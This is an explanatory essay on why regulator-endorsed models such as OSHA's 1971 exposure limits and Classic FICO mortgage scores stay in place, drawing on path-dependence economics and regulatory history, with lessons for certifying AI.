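# How regulator-endorsed models become entrenched and what that means for certified AI

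## What an endorsed model is and why it can outlast better ones

Regulators often need a figure that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount of a solvent that a worker can breathe for forty years without harm. They get it from a model, score, formula or test, and they often write one particular method into their rules. An endorsed model is one that a regulator requires or rewards with easier approval. With an endorsed model, companies know what they must do, inspectors can check it, and results from different companies can be compared. Problems arise when somebody builds a better model but the rule still specifies the old one, which in some fields has gone on for decades. Governments have now begun to certify and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which change within months, so it helps to know what kept older endorsements in place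 and what ended them.

### Forms of endorsement

The plainest form of endorsement is a mandate, which requires companies to use a named method. A safe harbour is looser. It protects a company that uses the named method from penalties on that point, but a company may use another method if it can defend the choice when challenged. Similarly, under a presumption of conformity, which is common in European Union product law, a product that follows a recognised standard counts as meeting the law until someone shows otherwise.

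Regulators also endorse products by comparison. A manufacturer wins approval for a new product by showing that it resembles one already on the market, so the older product becomes the standard even though no rule names it.

These arrangements differ in whether a company can benefit from a better model as soon as it appears. Under a mandate, the company gains nothing from it until the rule changes. Under a safe harbour or a presumption, the company can use it at once if it is willing to pay for the extra evidence and accept the legal risk. Approval by comparison favours products that resemble their predecessors, so a design that is better because it is very different may have no predecessor to be compared with.

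### Why users and regulators stay put

Some of the delay comes from switching costs, meaning whatever a user must spend or risk to move from one model to another. A typist who switches to a new keyboard layout types more slowly for weeks, even if the new layout is faster in the end.

Another source is network effects, which make a model worth more to each user because others use it too. Railways are the textbook case. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an economic history encyclopedia, explains that new lines have nearly always used the track gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured a different one, because through traffic is cheaper on a common gauge. Once a line is built, its owners have little reason to convert it unless neighbouring lines convert too.

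Institutional inertia is delay within the body that must approve a change, caused by procedure, mandate, staffing or fear of blame. A town's engineers may know that a junction needs a longer green light, for example, but still wait a year for the traffic survey, the committee vote and the signature. This can happen even when nobody disputes the change and the new timer costs almost nothing.

### One hundred firms and two equilibria

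A group can stay with a model even when every member would be better off if they all switched together. Suppose 100 firms use the same old model. The model alone is worth 10 to each firm, and every firm using it, including that firm, adds 0.1 because shared use makes results comparable and trained staff easy to find. With all 100 using it, each firm gets 20. A new model is worth 18 by itself plus the same 0.1 per user, and moving to it costs 3. If all the firms move, each gets 18 + 10 − 3 = 25, a gain of 5 per firm and 500 for the industry. But a firm that moves alone gets 18 + 0.1 − 3 = 15.1, so it loses 4.9.

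| What the other 99 firms do | This firm stays | This firm switches |
|---|---|---|
| All stay with the old model | 20 | 15.1 |
| 25 switch, 74 stay | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| All switch to the new model | 10.1 | 25 |

The first and last rows each contain an equilibrium, in which no firm can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In one equilibrium every firm stays, and in the other every firm moves. The tipping point is 25 firms. Once that many have moved, the next firm gains by following, but a firm that moves earlier loses.

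The old equilibrium is a mistake only if the switching cost is low enough. If that cost rises from 3 to 9, each firm ends up with 19 when all of them switch, which is less than the 20 it started with. Staying with the old model is then the right decision, even though the new one is still better.

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner proved that an industry does not get stuck in the worse equilibrium if its firms have identical preferences and know it. If 100 such firms decide one after another, the last will switch once the other 99 have. The 99th firm therefore knows that its own move will complete the switch if the first 98 have moved, and the same reasoning runs back to the first firm, which can move safely. The proof fails when each firm knows only its own gain from switching. A firm mildly in favour of the new model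 will then follow others but will not lead, and if all the firms are like that, none of them switches. Talking to each other helps if all the firms favour the change, but it can make the inertia worse if their preferences differ.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, then studied gradual switches, in which users replace equipment a few at a time. Early adopters bear most of the temporary disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which can produce "excess inertia". The model can also produce "excess momentum", in which newcomers adopt a new standard without considering the losses to users left on the old one, so a fast switch may not be a beneficial one.

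Under a mandate, a firm among the 100 that moves alone to an unapproved model could lose its licence or its sales, a loss much greater than 4.9. The tipping point also disappears, because 60 early movers would face the same penalties as one. But the regulator can move all 100 firms on the same day by changing one rule, so no firm has to go first.

### Path dependence and its critics

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. The typewriter keyboard made the idea famous. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs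 without typebars had no jamming problem, and one of them had a layout whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. But when touch typing arrived, its teachers built it around QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David attributed QWERTY's persistence to "technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and quasi-irreversibility of investment". The layout a typist had memorized had to match the machine's, so every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and every new machine made the skill more useful to typists. Manufacturers adapted their machines to existing typists because rearranging keys was cheap and retraining typists was not. As evidence that the result was bad, David cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s, according to which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak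 keyboard would pay for itself within ten days.

Brian Arthur, an economist who worked on competing technologies, supplied the mathematics, using an urn that holds balls of several colours. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes that colour slightly more likely to be drawn next. Arthur and his co-authors proved that in a generalised version of this process, where the advantage of being ahead grows without bound, the share of one colour tends to 100 percent with probability one. Nobody can predict which colour it will be, and the early draws, which are close to pure chance, have most of the influence.

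Any account of entrenched models has to answer a rebuttal that Liebowitz and Margolis published a decade after David's article. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they pointed out that an old standard can survive for very different reasons, using the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats as an example. If the two formats were equally good, the winner was decided by accident and nobody lost anything. If Beta proved better later, in ways that buyers could not have foreseen, they may regret their choice, but they made no error given what they knew. Economists have a failure to explain only if people knew, or know now, that the alternative was worth more than the cost of switching, and if some feasible arrangement would have let them switch. Liebowitz and Margolis call such a failure "remediable", and they think it is rare. For example, a factory that keeps an old machine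 may look locked in, but its choice is sensible if running that machine costs less than buying and running a new one.

The critics have the stronger case on the keyboard itself. Liebowitz and Margolis had disputed David's evidence in an earlier paper, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its French and German variants were efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their settings. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, answered that the policy implications of path dependence were subtler than his critics presumed. His answer leaves the general mechanism intact but does not restore QWERTY as an example of it.

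The critics' confidence is limited to markets, though. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) judged that claims of lock-in to inferior standards lacked empirical support in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known." Endorsed models belong largely to nonmarket contexts. In an ordinary market of 100 firms, the seller of a better product can give it away to the first 25 and earn the money back from the other 75. If a regulator mandates the existing standard, the seller can only petition the regulator and wait.

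### A test for lock-in

A model is locked in, rather than merely long-lived, when it stays in use even though an available alternative is worth more than the cost of switching to it. Showing this in a particular case requires answering three questions.

The first question is whether a better model was available at the time. A model does not count if it exists only in hindsight or if nobody has tried it on the task in question. The second is whether the gain was larger than the switching cost. This calculation has to include everyone affected, because the people who would benefit from a better model (borrowers, patients, workers) are often not the ones who would pay for the change. The third is who could have ordered the change, which restates the critics' demand for a feasible arrangement in terms of legal authority. If one agency could have acted with the powers it had, its inaction needs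 an explanation. If no one could, the fault lies in how the legislature divided the powers.

### Workplace exposure limits

Endorsed models commonly become outdated through fixed references, rules that name one dated version of a model or standard, so that adopting a newer version requires a new rule. The permissible exposure limits enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, are an extreme example. Each limit sets the maximum amount of one substance allowed in workplace air. Congress gave the new agency two years to adopt existing standards by a fast procedure, without public hearings. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency used this power in 1971 to adopt about 400 limits based on a 1968 list from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists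 (ACGIH), a private scientific association, and about 25 from a standards body. Most of these limits guard against acute effects and do not account for later research on chronic illness at lower doses.

Congress had called it essential that OSHA keep improving these standards, but the procedure for revising them was far more demanding than the one for adopting them. OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone requests one. It must also show that a new limit is technically and economically feasible. In 1980 the Supreme Court added that OSHA must prove that exposure at the existing limit poses a significant risk before lowering the limit. By 1988 the agency had finished 24 standards for individual substances.

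The ACGIH had meanwhile kept revising its list, and in 1989 OSHA tried to catch up in a single rule, using the 1987–88 edition as a guide to which substances to include. The rule lowered 212 limits, set 164 for substances that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised one (OSHA 1993). The agency discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms. It estimated that the new limits would prevent 683 deaths a year.

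Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too thin, and unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. They contested only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 428. According to Justia's text of *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, the judges held that OSHA may cover many substances in one rule, but that each limit must rest on its own evidence. For most substances, the agency had summarised some studies and then set a limit without estimating the risk. The limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on a single study, which had found almost no effect in animals at several times that concentration. For carbon tetrachloride, OSHA conceded that its new limit would still allow 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime, and cited a lack of time.

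These are fair criticisms of the 1989 rule. But the judgment restored older limits that had never faced the same scrutiny, because the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a change. OSHA tried again in 1995 with a list of 60 substances, which it cut to 20 and then to seven, but after several years of research it issued no rule. Almost everyone at its 1996 meeting with industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach. As of October 2014, 95 percent of the limits still dated from 1971 (Claims Journal, 2014).

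OSHA now tells employers that many of its exposure limits are "outdated and inadequate". It prints newer limits beside them and recommends that employers consider those, but it still enforces the old ones. According to AIHA's *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026), the changes to chemical standards pending in the summer of 2026 concerned respirators.

The case for lock-in is persuasive for the 1971 list as a whole but open for any single chemical, because OSHA's own estimates of the gain from better limits, though favourable, were too coarse for the court. Better limits were available for many substances. The ACGIH list alone would not prove this, because the association considers only health and advises against turning its values into law without a study of cost and feasibility. California's limits are stronger evidence, because the state enforces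 them and sets them under legal requirements for risk and feasibility much like the federal ones. OSHA could have updated the limits one substance at a time, and Congress could have changed the procedure. Institutional inertia, most of it written into law, keeps the 1971 list in place. Network effects matter little, because a company can adopt a stricter limit without waiting for its competitors, and many large ones have.

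### The search for rules with built-in revision

OSHA's difficulty would matter less if most regulators had a working routine for reopening old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for such routines in US federal regulation, mainly in health, safety and the environment. A routine counted if the agency had committed in advance to re-examine the rule from scratch and someone was gathering new evidence for that review. Of the 32 candidates they assembled from a legal survey, interviews and earlier reform efforts, five met both conditions.

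Six of the rejected candidates were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything about their effects. Others had studied their rules without adjusting them. The highway safety agency produced a series of such studies, and its staff knew of no case in which one had led to an adjustment. Presidents of both parties had ordered reviews of existing regulations since 1978, but these had little visible effect, and only one of the efforts left a public account of its results.

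Of the five that qualified, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) air quality programme is the most developed. Congress required a scientific review of each major pollutant standard every five years. EPA scientists summarise the evidence and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. The agency has often missed the deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits. Still, the reviews changed what the EPA measures. The standard for airborne particles first covered visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, then those under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller ones to illness. In aviation, an independent board that investigates accidents and has no part in certifying aircraft provides the new evidence. The other three programmes cover the safety of drugs after approval, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

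In the cases McCray and colleagues examined most closely, pressure for revision came from outside the agency. Congress designed the air quality reviews and made the accident board independent. No agency had promoted revision enthusiastically, and officials gave reasonable explanations: a rule that may soon disappear is hard to enforce, an agency that reverses itself looks weak, and the budget for writing new rules is already short. Regulated firms do not press for revision either, perhaps because they would rather plan around a poor rule than a changing one. The problem also reinforces itself, because once a decision looks permanent, nobody pays for research that might overturn it, and the evidence for change is never produced.

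The survey was informal, and its 32 candidates were places where someone had reported an effort at revision. We therefore can't infer much about regulation in general from the five that had a routine, except that the share among ordinary rules is presumably lower. The survey also didn't measure how much the rules in those five programmes improved. Routines can also lapse. The scientific panel that sets recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals used to review them about every five years, but its core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995, and each review since then has had to wait for enough sponsors. It took nine government agencies, two of them Canadian, to sponsor the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium.

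## How Classic FICO became the required mortgage score and kept its place, 1995 to 2022

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. In the United States, scoring companies calculate it from payment records that lenders send to the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The best-known scores come from FICO (formally Fair Isaac Corporation), which licenses its formulas to the bureaus. Each bureau runs the formula on its own files, so one person usually has three FICO scores, each between 300 and 850. The scores do not take income or occupation into account.

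Many lenders sell their mortgages soon after making them, and the main buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The federal government set up Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970 to keep money flowing into home loans. They bundle the loans into securities, sell these to investors and guarantee the payments. Both have private shareholders, but since 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has regulated them and, as conservator, controlled them.

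For more than two decades, a lender that wanted to sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to supply the borrower's FICO scores if the borrower had any. No statute named FICO. The requirement was part of the two companies' purchase terms, so a lender could avoid it by keeping the loan or selling it to someone else. But it was effectively mandatory for lenders that depended on selling to these two companies.

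### How a commercial score became a condition of sale

*From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) reconstructs the adoption of Classic FICO from trade journals, government documents and interviews with former Fair Isaac staff. In the early 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac controlled the quality of loans with thick rulebooks. Lenders graded loans by letter but interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A- could look much like another's B. Brokers could also cheat, because the credit report in a mortgage file was a merged document that they could alter by hand.

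Fair Isaac already sold scores for credit cards and small loans, and it hoped to build a separate mortgage score from these merged reports. The two companies refused to buy loans scored on data that brokers could change. They were also automating their own decisions. Fannie Mae in particular tried artificial intelligence programs trained to reproduce the judgments of human underwriters, who approve or reject loans. The programs were fast and consistent, but they copied the underwriters instead of predicting defaults. By the mid-1990s, statistical models built on records of past loans had largely replaced these programs.

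Freddie Mac used the ready-made FICO score as one input to its statistical model, alongside facts such as the size of the down payment, although it could have used raw credit bureau data instead. Much of the score's appeal was probably that brokers could not tamper with it. According to Poon, however, Freddie Mac did not explain its reasoning even to the score's makers.

Freddie Mac announced the decision in an industry letter of July 11, 1995, and set a score of 660 as the rough threshold for a prime loan. Its data showed that borrowers under 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than borrowers over 660. Freddie Mac meant 660 as a soft minimum, and a borrower's other strengths could make up for a lower score. But underwriters, investors and regulators soon treated 660 as the border of prime lending, and loans below it became known as subprime.

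Fannie Mae adopted the same convention that October. Industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. When one large buyer starts screening loans with a useful score, a competitor that doesn't use the score ends up with the loans that the first buyer rejects. This pushes buyers towards the same score even if they gain nothing from being compatible with each other.

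Standard & Poor's, a credit rating agency, spread the score to the part of the market that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not control. It rated securities backed by other mortgages, and it offered to validate the underwriting software that private lenders were building. It used FICO scores as one of the benchmarks in that validation, so software makers had good reason to include them. Vendors also had to promise to notify Standard & Poor's of any change to their systems, and explain its effect, before making it. In 1998, about half of prime mortgages and 30 percent of non-prime ones had a credit score in their underwriting data, and by 2003 virtually all of them did.

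The score's place had come to depend heavily on its use as a common measure of credit risk. Around 2000, politicians objected that nobody outside Fair Isaac could see how the formula worked, and Fannie Mae removed FICO scores from its own risk model, using the underlying credit records instead. It still required lenders to submit the scores. Poon infers that investors needed them to compare Fannie Mae's securities with other issuers'.

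### Classic FICO and the route of a single score

"Classic FICO" is the industry's name for three related formulas, one for each bureau: FICO Score 5 at Equifax, FICO Score 4 at TransUnion and FICO Score 2 at Experian. The TransUnion version dates from 2004, so the required formulas had changed at least once since 1995. They did not change again after that. According to FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017), Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had used this set for more than 12 years and accepted no other score. Their terms for buying loans specified these versions.

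Suppose a borrower's scores from the three credit bureaus are 698, 712 and 725. A reseller, a firm that buys files from the bureaus, merges the three reports and scores into one document called a tri-merge report. The lender then picks one representative score by a set rule, typically the middle one, which here is 712. That score first determines which loans the borrower can get, since some, such as loans for 97 percent of a home's value, require a minimum score.

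The application then goes through automated underwriting software. Freddie Mac's program uses the score together with income, assets, debts and down payment. Fannie Mae's program checks that the score meets the minimum and then assesses risk from the credit report itself. If the loan passes, a pricing table sets an extra fee based on the 712 score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two approved borrowers can therefore pay different fees because of their scores.

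If the loan exceeds 80 percent of the home's value, the lender usually needs mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss if the borrower defaults. Insurers base premiums partly on the borrower's credit score and file their rates with each state's insurance regulator. The financial requirements insurers must meet to do business with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also depend partly on borrowers' scores, as do many of the contracts insurers use to pass risk to reinsurers.

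Finally, the loan goes into a security, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac discloses the score to investors, who use it to estimate defaults and prepayments. Prepayments matter because a borrower who refinances early stops paying the interest the investor expected. In the largest market for these securities, buyers can agree on a price before they know which loans they will get because they regard the securities as close substitutes. A second kind of score could make the securities less alike, and FHFA worried that they would then become harder to trade.

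FHFA asked participants what a new score would force them to change:

| Party | What it would have to rebuild |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Minimum scores, underwriting software, pricing grids, disclosures to investors |
| Resellers | Software that merges reports and sends them to lenders |
| Lenders | Credit policies and any underwriting software of their own, with a second process for loans sold to buyers that use a different score |
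| Mortgage insurers | Pricing models and premium schedules, followed by new rate filings in each state |
| Investors | Models of default and prepayment |

None of these parties could finish alone, because an insurer cannot file premiums for a new score until it has enough past loans with that score to estimate losses, and a lender cannot quote a full price until the insurer has filed.

### The 2017 review

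In 2015, FHFA told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to study a replacement for Classic FICO. They compared it with two newer models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The three credit bureaus launched VantageScore, a rival to FICO, in 2006 through a company they own in equal shares. On December 20, 2017, FHFA published the findings and asked the industry for advice.

All three models drew on the same bureau files. The two newer ones gave less weight to medical debt, ignored collection debts the borrower had paid, and counted rent payments in the few cases where landlords reported them. VantageScore could also score more people. Both FICO models needed an account at least six months old and account activity reported in the past six months, whereas VantageScore could score someone whose only account was a three-month-old credit card.

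Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac measured each score's accuracy on loans they had bought, counted how many applicants each model could score, and simulated whether their underwriting software would approve more loans with a newer score. FHFA concluded that the results "revealed only marginal benefits" from requiring a different score. The underwriting software predicted default more precisely than any score alone, whichever score it used, because it also considered facts such as income and assets.

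The agency nevertheless thought an update desirable. It called the newer models slightly more accurate and noted that their makers had taken account of economic changes since the financial crisis. It set out four options:

- **Single score:** lenders would deliver either FICO 9 or VantageScore 3.0, whichever FHFA chose.
- **Both scores:** lenders would deliver both on every loan where both existed.
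- **Lender's choice:** each lender would pick one of the two and stay with it for a fixed period, such as a year.
- **Waterfall:** one score would be primary, and lenders could use the other for borrowers whom the primary model could not score.

The fixed period in the third option was meant to prevent gaming. A lender free to choose loan by loan would submit whichever score was higher, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would charge too little for the risk. A 620 on one model does not imply the same chance of default as a 620 on the other, and adding or subtracting a constant could not make the two scores equivalent, because the models rank borrowers in somewhat different orders.

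Lenders use the scores and earn money by making loans, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear much of the loss when the loans fail. If models competed, a scoring company could therefore win customers with a more generous model instead of a more accurate one, which FHFA called a possible "race to the bottom". FHFA also pointed out that the credit bureaus owned VantageScore, controlled the data behind both VantageScore and FICO scores, and set the price lenders paid for each.

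Industry participants told the agency they would need at least 12 to 24 months to start using a new score, and that any option with two scores would take longer than a simple replacement. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac estimated that their own part of the work would take 12 to 18 months. They could not start until they had finished a shared system for issuing securities, which they expected to do in 2019.

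If FHFA had chosen VantageScore 3.0 or FICO 9 in 2018, the score would have come into use in 2020 at the earliest. By then it would have been at least six years old, since VantageScore 3.0 came out in 2013 and FICO 9 in 2014. The bureaus' company announced VantageScore 4.0 in 2017, during the review, but FHFA left it out and warned that adding it could delay the decision further. FHFA described this as part of a broader difficulty, because developers keep releasing new versions and each review costs money and disrupts operations. It proposed no schedule for future reviews.

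### Whether Classic FICO was locked in by 2017

FHFA's findings make lock-in hard to prove. Better models were available, but lock-in also requires the gain from switching to exceed the cost, and nobody had calculated either. FHFA was still asking companies what each option would cost them and how it should judge when the benefits were large enough. Much of the usual case for a new score is that it predicts default better, but the underwriting software had already captured most of that benefit. The software could also assess applicants with no score, a feature that Fannie Mae added in 2016 and Freddie Mac in 2017, which weakened VantageScore's claim to bring in people whom FICO could not score.

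There was also a reasonable argument for keeping an old model, because it has evidence from actual use that a new one lacks. FICO advertises Classic FICO as the only score proven before, during and after the 2008 financial crisis, and promises lenders that "it will be the same score 20 years from now." Analysts can run a newer formula on archived credit files from 2008 to see how it would have ranked borrowers, but not how lenders would have behaved if they had been using it.

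But the tests probably understated the gain. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac measured accuracy on loans they had bought, and those borrowers had already passed a screen that included Classic FICO. People whom Classic FICO had scored too low were less likely to be in the sample, so the tests gave little information about the errors that a newer score was most likely to correct. The count of applicants also missed people whom lenders had turned away before submitting an application.

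The underwriting software also replaces the score only in the approval decision. The pricing grid and the insurer's premium schedule still use the score. The software could approve a borrower who paid off a medical bill long ago, but the borrower could still pay more because Classic FICO counted the bill. A better score would remove that surcharge, though other borrowers would pay slightly more if total fees stayed the same. Pricing would be fairer, a benefit that FHFA's three tests did not measure.

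On this evidence, keeping Classic FICO was a defensible choice in 2017, and lock-in in the strict sense is unproven. Network effects explain why no lender or insurer moved first, but not why everyone stayed, because FHFA could have ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to change on the same date. The companies it consulted all said the two should use a common timetable. The remaining explanations are a real but uncounted switching cost and institutional inertia at FHFA, which had been studying the question for more than two years and had not yet chosen.

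### The 2018 Act and the 2019 rule

FHFA had planned to decide in 2018, but Congress changed the procedure first. In May 2018 it passed the Credit Score Competition Act, a bill meant to open the mortgage market to scores other than FICO's, as section 310 of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Under section 310, if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a credit score, they had to validate and approve the model through a published process, under standards that FHFA would set by regulation. The process had to consider the model's accuracy, its record in predicting default, and whether its use was consistent with the companies' safety and soundness. The law did not choose a score, and the companies remained free to require none.

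In July 2018 FHFA stopped working on the choice between FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0 and began writing the regulation. Its first draft, that December, would have excluded any model whose developer had ownership ties to the credit bureaus. That would have shut out VantageScore, FICO's only established rival, even though the law was meant to promote competition. The final rule of August 2019 dropped the exclusion and made the effect on competition one of the things to assess.

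The rule set out four stages for reviewing a credit score model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invite applications, check that each is complete, test the score statistically, and then study the business consequences, including costs to the industry. FHFA must agree before either company can approve or reject a model. For the first time, a developer could apply for approval instead of waiting for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or FHFA to start a review.

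The same law slowed the replacement of Classic FICO. Before 2018, FHFA could have told the two companies to switch after an informal consultation. Now it had to write a rule, wait for applications and complete each stage, while Classic FICO remained the required score. The first approvals came in 2022, for FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Neither of the newer models FHFA had compared in 2017 ever became the required score, so its worry about keeping up with new versions had been justified.

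### What FICO charged for the score

For most of this period the score was cheap. FICO receives a royalty each time someone buys a score for a mortgage application, and HousingWire puts that royalty at about $0.50 to $0.60 in 2018. It then rose steeply:

| Year | FICO's charge per mortgage score |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About $0.50 to $0.60 |
| 2023 | $0.60 to $2.75, depending on the customer's tier |
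| 2024 | $3.50 |
| 2025 | $4.95 |
| 2026 | $10, or $4.95 plus $33 if the loan closes |

Since a standard application needs three scores, FICO's fees for one borrower rose from under $2 to $30 at the flat rate. Lenders often absorb the cost when an application fails, and some buyers pay for several credit checks before they find a home.

Critics attribute the increases to the requirement. US Senator Hawley (2026), who opened an investigation into FICO's prices, wrote to the company that a regulatory framework had "cemented" its dominance. He put the operating margin of FICO's scores business at about 88 percent and estimated that the latest increase could cost the industry some $500 million. Bob Broeksmit, the head of the Mortgage Bankers Association, had made a similar complaint to HousingWire about the 2025 price. He said the government required lenders to buy FICO scores and three credit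 reports, and accused the suppliers of using "oligopoly powers" to raise prices much faster than inflation.

FICO answered that its royalty was a small part of the bill. In 2025 a merged report with scores cost from $80 to well over $100, and FICO received about 15 percent of that on average. The bureaus and resellers set the final price and kept the rest. FICO also said that its old contracts with the bureaus had prevented it from raising the royalty for decades, leaving the price far below what the score was worth to lenders and investors.

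For 2026, FICO offered resellers a direct licence that bypasses the bureaus. Resellers calculate the scores themselves and pay FICO either $10 per score or $4.95 plus the closing fee. FICO says the $10 option is not an increase, because the bureaus charged resellers an average of $10 in 2025. Hawley calls the same change a doubling. Both are right, because resellers on the flat rate still pay $10 and lenders save nothing, but FICO now receives the full amount instead of $4.95.

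The $4.95 option costs most lenders more than its listed price. It saves a lender $5.05 on every score it buys but adds the $33 fee for every score behind a completed loan, so it is cheaper overall only if fewer than about 15 percent of the applications the lender scores end in a loan. A lender that closes half of them would pay an average of $21.45 per score, though it would also avoid the fees for reissuing scores.

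FICO's main defence is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted an existing standard rather than creating one. According to FICO, about 99 percent of the scores lenders use in decisions are for purposes other than making mortgages, and most lenders outside the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac system also choose its scores. Poon's history supports this defence for credit cards and small loans, where FICO was well established before 1995, but not for mortgages. Fair Isaac had been trying to sell mortgage lenders a different product, and scores became universal in mortgage files only in the years after Freddie Mac's letter.

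FICO's revenue also shows that it was able to charge the most in the market where its customers had the least freedom to leave. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that mortgages account for about 1 percent of the scores used in lending decisions but brought in 58 percent of FICO's score revenue in its fourth fiscal quarter of 2026. Revenue from mortgage originations rose 72 percent in that quarter even though volumes fell. Some difference in price is natural, because a mortgage is a much larger loan than a credit card balance.

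The requirement alone can't explain the price increase, because it was in force for more than twenty years while the price hardly moved. It gave FICO the power to raise prices, and FICO says the new contracts let it use that power. The 2017 review therefore left out a large cost of staying locked in to a single supplier. FHFA did ask then whether the requirement had created a monopoly, but with the royalty at around fifty cents, a tenfold increase was hard to foresee.

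FICO is changing its prices again for 2027. Ehsan reports that it will negotiate them with each customer, and that lenders in a preferred programme, announced at $10 per score, will see no increase. *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time* (Sexton, 2026) describes a network of independent lenders that asked FICO in late November to delay the change from January 1 to April 1, because many of its members did not yet know what they would pay. FICO replied that the 2027 prices include no fee on completed loans and that resellers set the final price.

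### The antitrust cases

Buyers of credit scores have been suing FICO in a federal court in Chicago since 2020. According to PYMNTS's *FICO Loses Bid to Dismiss Antitrust Claims Over Credit Scoring Market*, the plaintiffs include credit unions, real estate brokerages and car dealers, who accuse FICO of protecting a monopoly through anticompetitive agreements and baseless lawsuits. The alleged conduct matters because US law does not forbid a company to hold a monopoly or charge high prices. The plaintiffs also sued the three bureaus, alleging that FICO and the bureaus together had caused them to overpay, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re FICO Antitrust Litigation Related Cases*.

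In November 2024 Judge Edmond Chang let the monopolization claims against FICO proceed and permanently dismissed the others, according to Bloomberg Law's *FICO Loses Bid to Nix Monopolization Claims in Credit Scores Case* (2024). He dismissed the bureaus from the case entirely, finding that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a conspiracy between the bureaus and FICO, according to *Winston Scores Decisive Victory in Case Against Nation’s Largest Credit Reporting* by Winston & Strawn, the firm that defended Equifax. The ruling did not establish that FICO had broken the law, because at that stage a court decides only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true.

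Two years later FICO set aside $65 million for an antitrust settlement, according to Ehsan, who found the charge in the company's results for the quarter ending in September 2026. Such a charge is the amount a company expects to pay, not an admission of wrongdoing. Ehsan does not connect it to a particular case, so it may or may not cover the Chicago litigation. The sum is about 6 percent of the scores business's fiscal 2025 revenue of $1.17 billion.

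## How rival credit scores entered the mortgage market, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, FHFA approved two models, FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Both use trended data, which track how a borrower's balances change over time, while Classic FICO uses balances from a single date. Both also count rent payments that appear in the credit file. FHFA planned to retire Classic FICO after a transition of several years and then require both new scores, where available, on every loan, but it later abandoned that plan. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), lenders now choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan they sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. FICO 10T is not yet eligible, and Classic FICO has no retirement date.

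### The advice that FHFA overruled

Scoring companies had submitted five models for approval. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tested them and sent FHFA their recommendations in December 2021 and January 2022, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Analysis of Credit Score Models Was Consistent with Applicable Requirements* (2024). The recommendations stayed confidential until February 2026, when the Housing Policy Council, an industry group, published documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both advised FHFA to approve only FICO 10T and reject VantageScore 4.0 and three other FICO products, according to *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* in National Mortgage News.

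FHFA approved VantageScore anyway. The 2018 Act describes a process in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decide, but FHFA's 2019 rule had given the agency the final decision. National Taxpayers Union's *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie, Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring*, an attack on the decision, quotes FHFA's reasons from the documents. The agency expected more accurate models to help people with thin credit histories get credit. It also wanted a new competitor in a hard-to-enter market, so it approved the most accurate model from each of the two applicants. FHFA acknowledged that replacing one score with two would be "a lengthy and costly undertaking."

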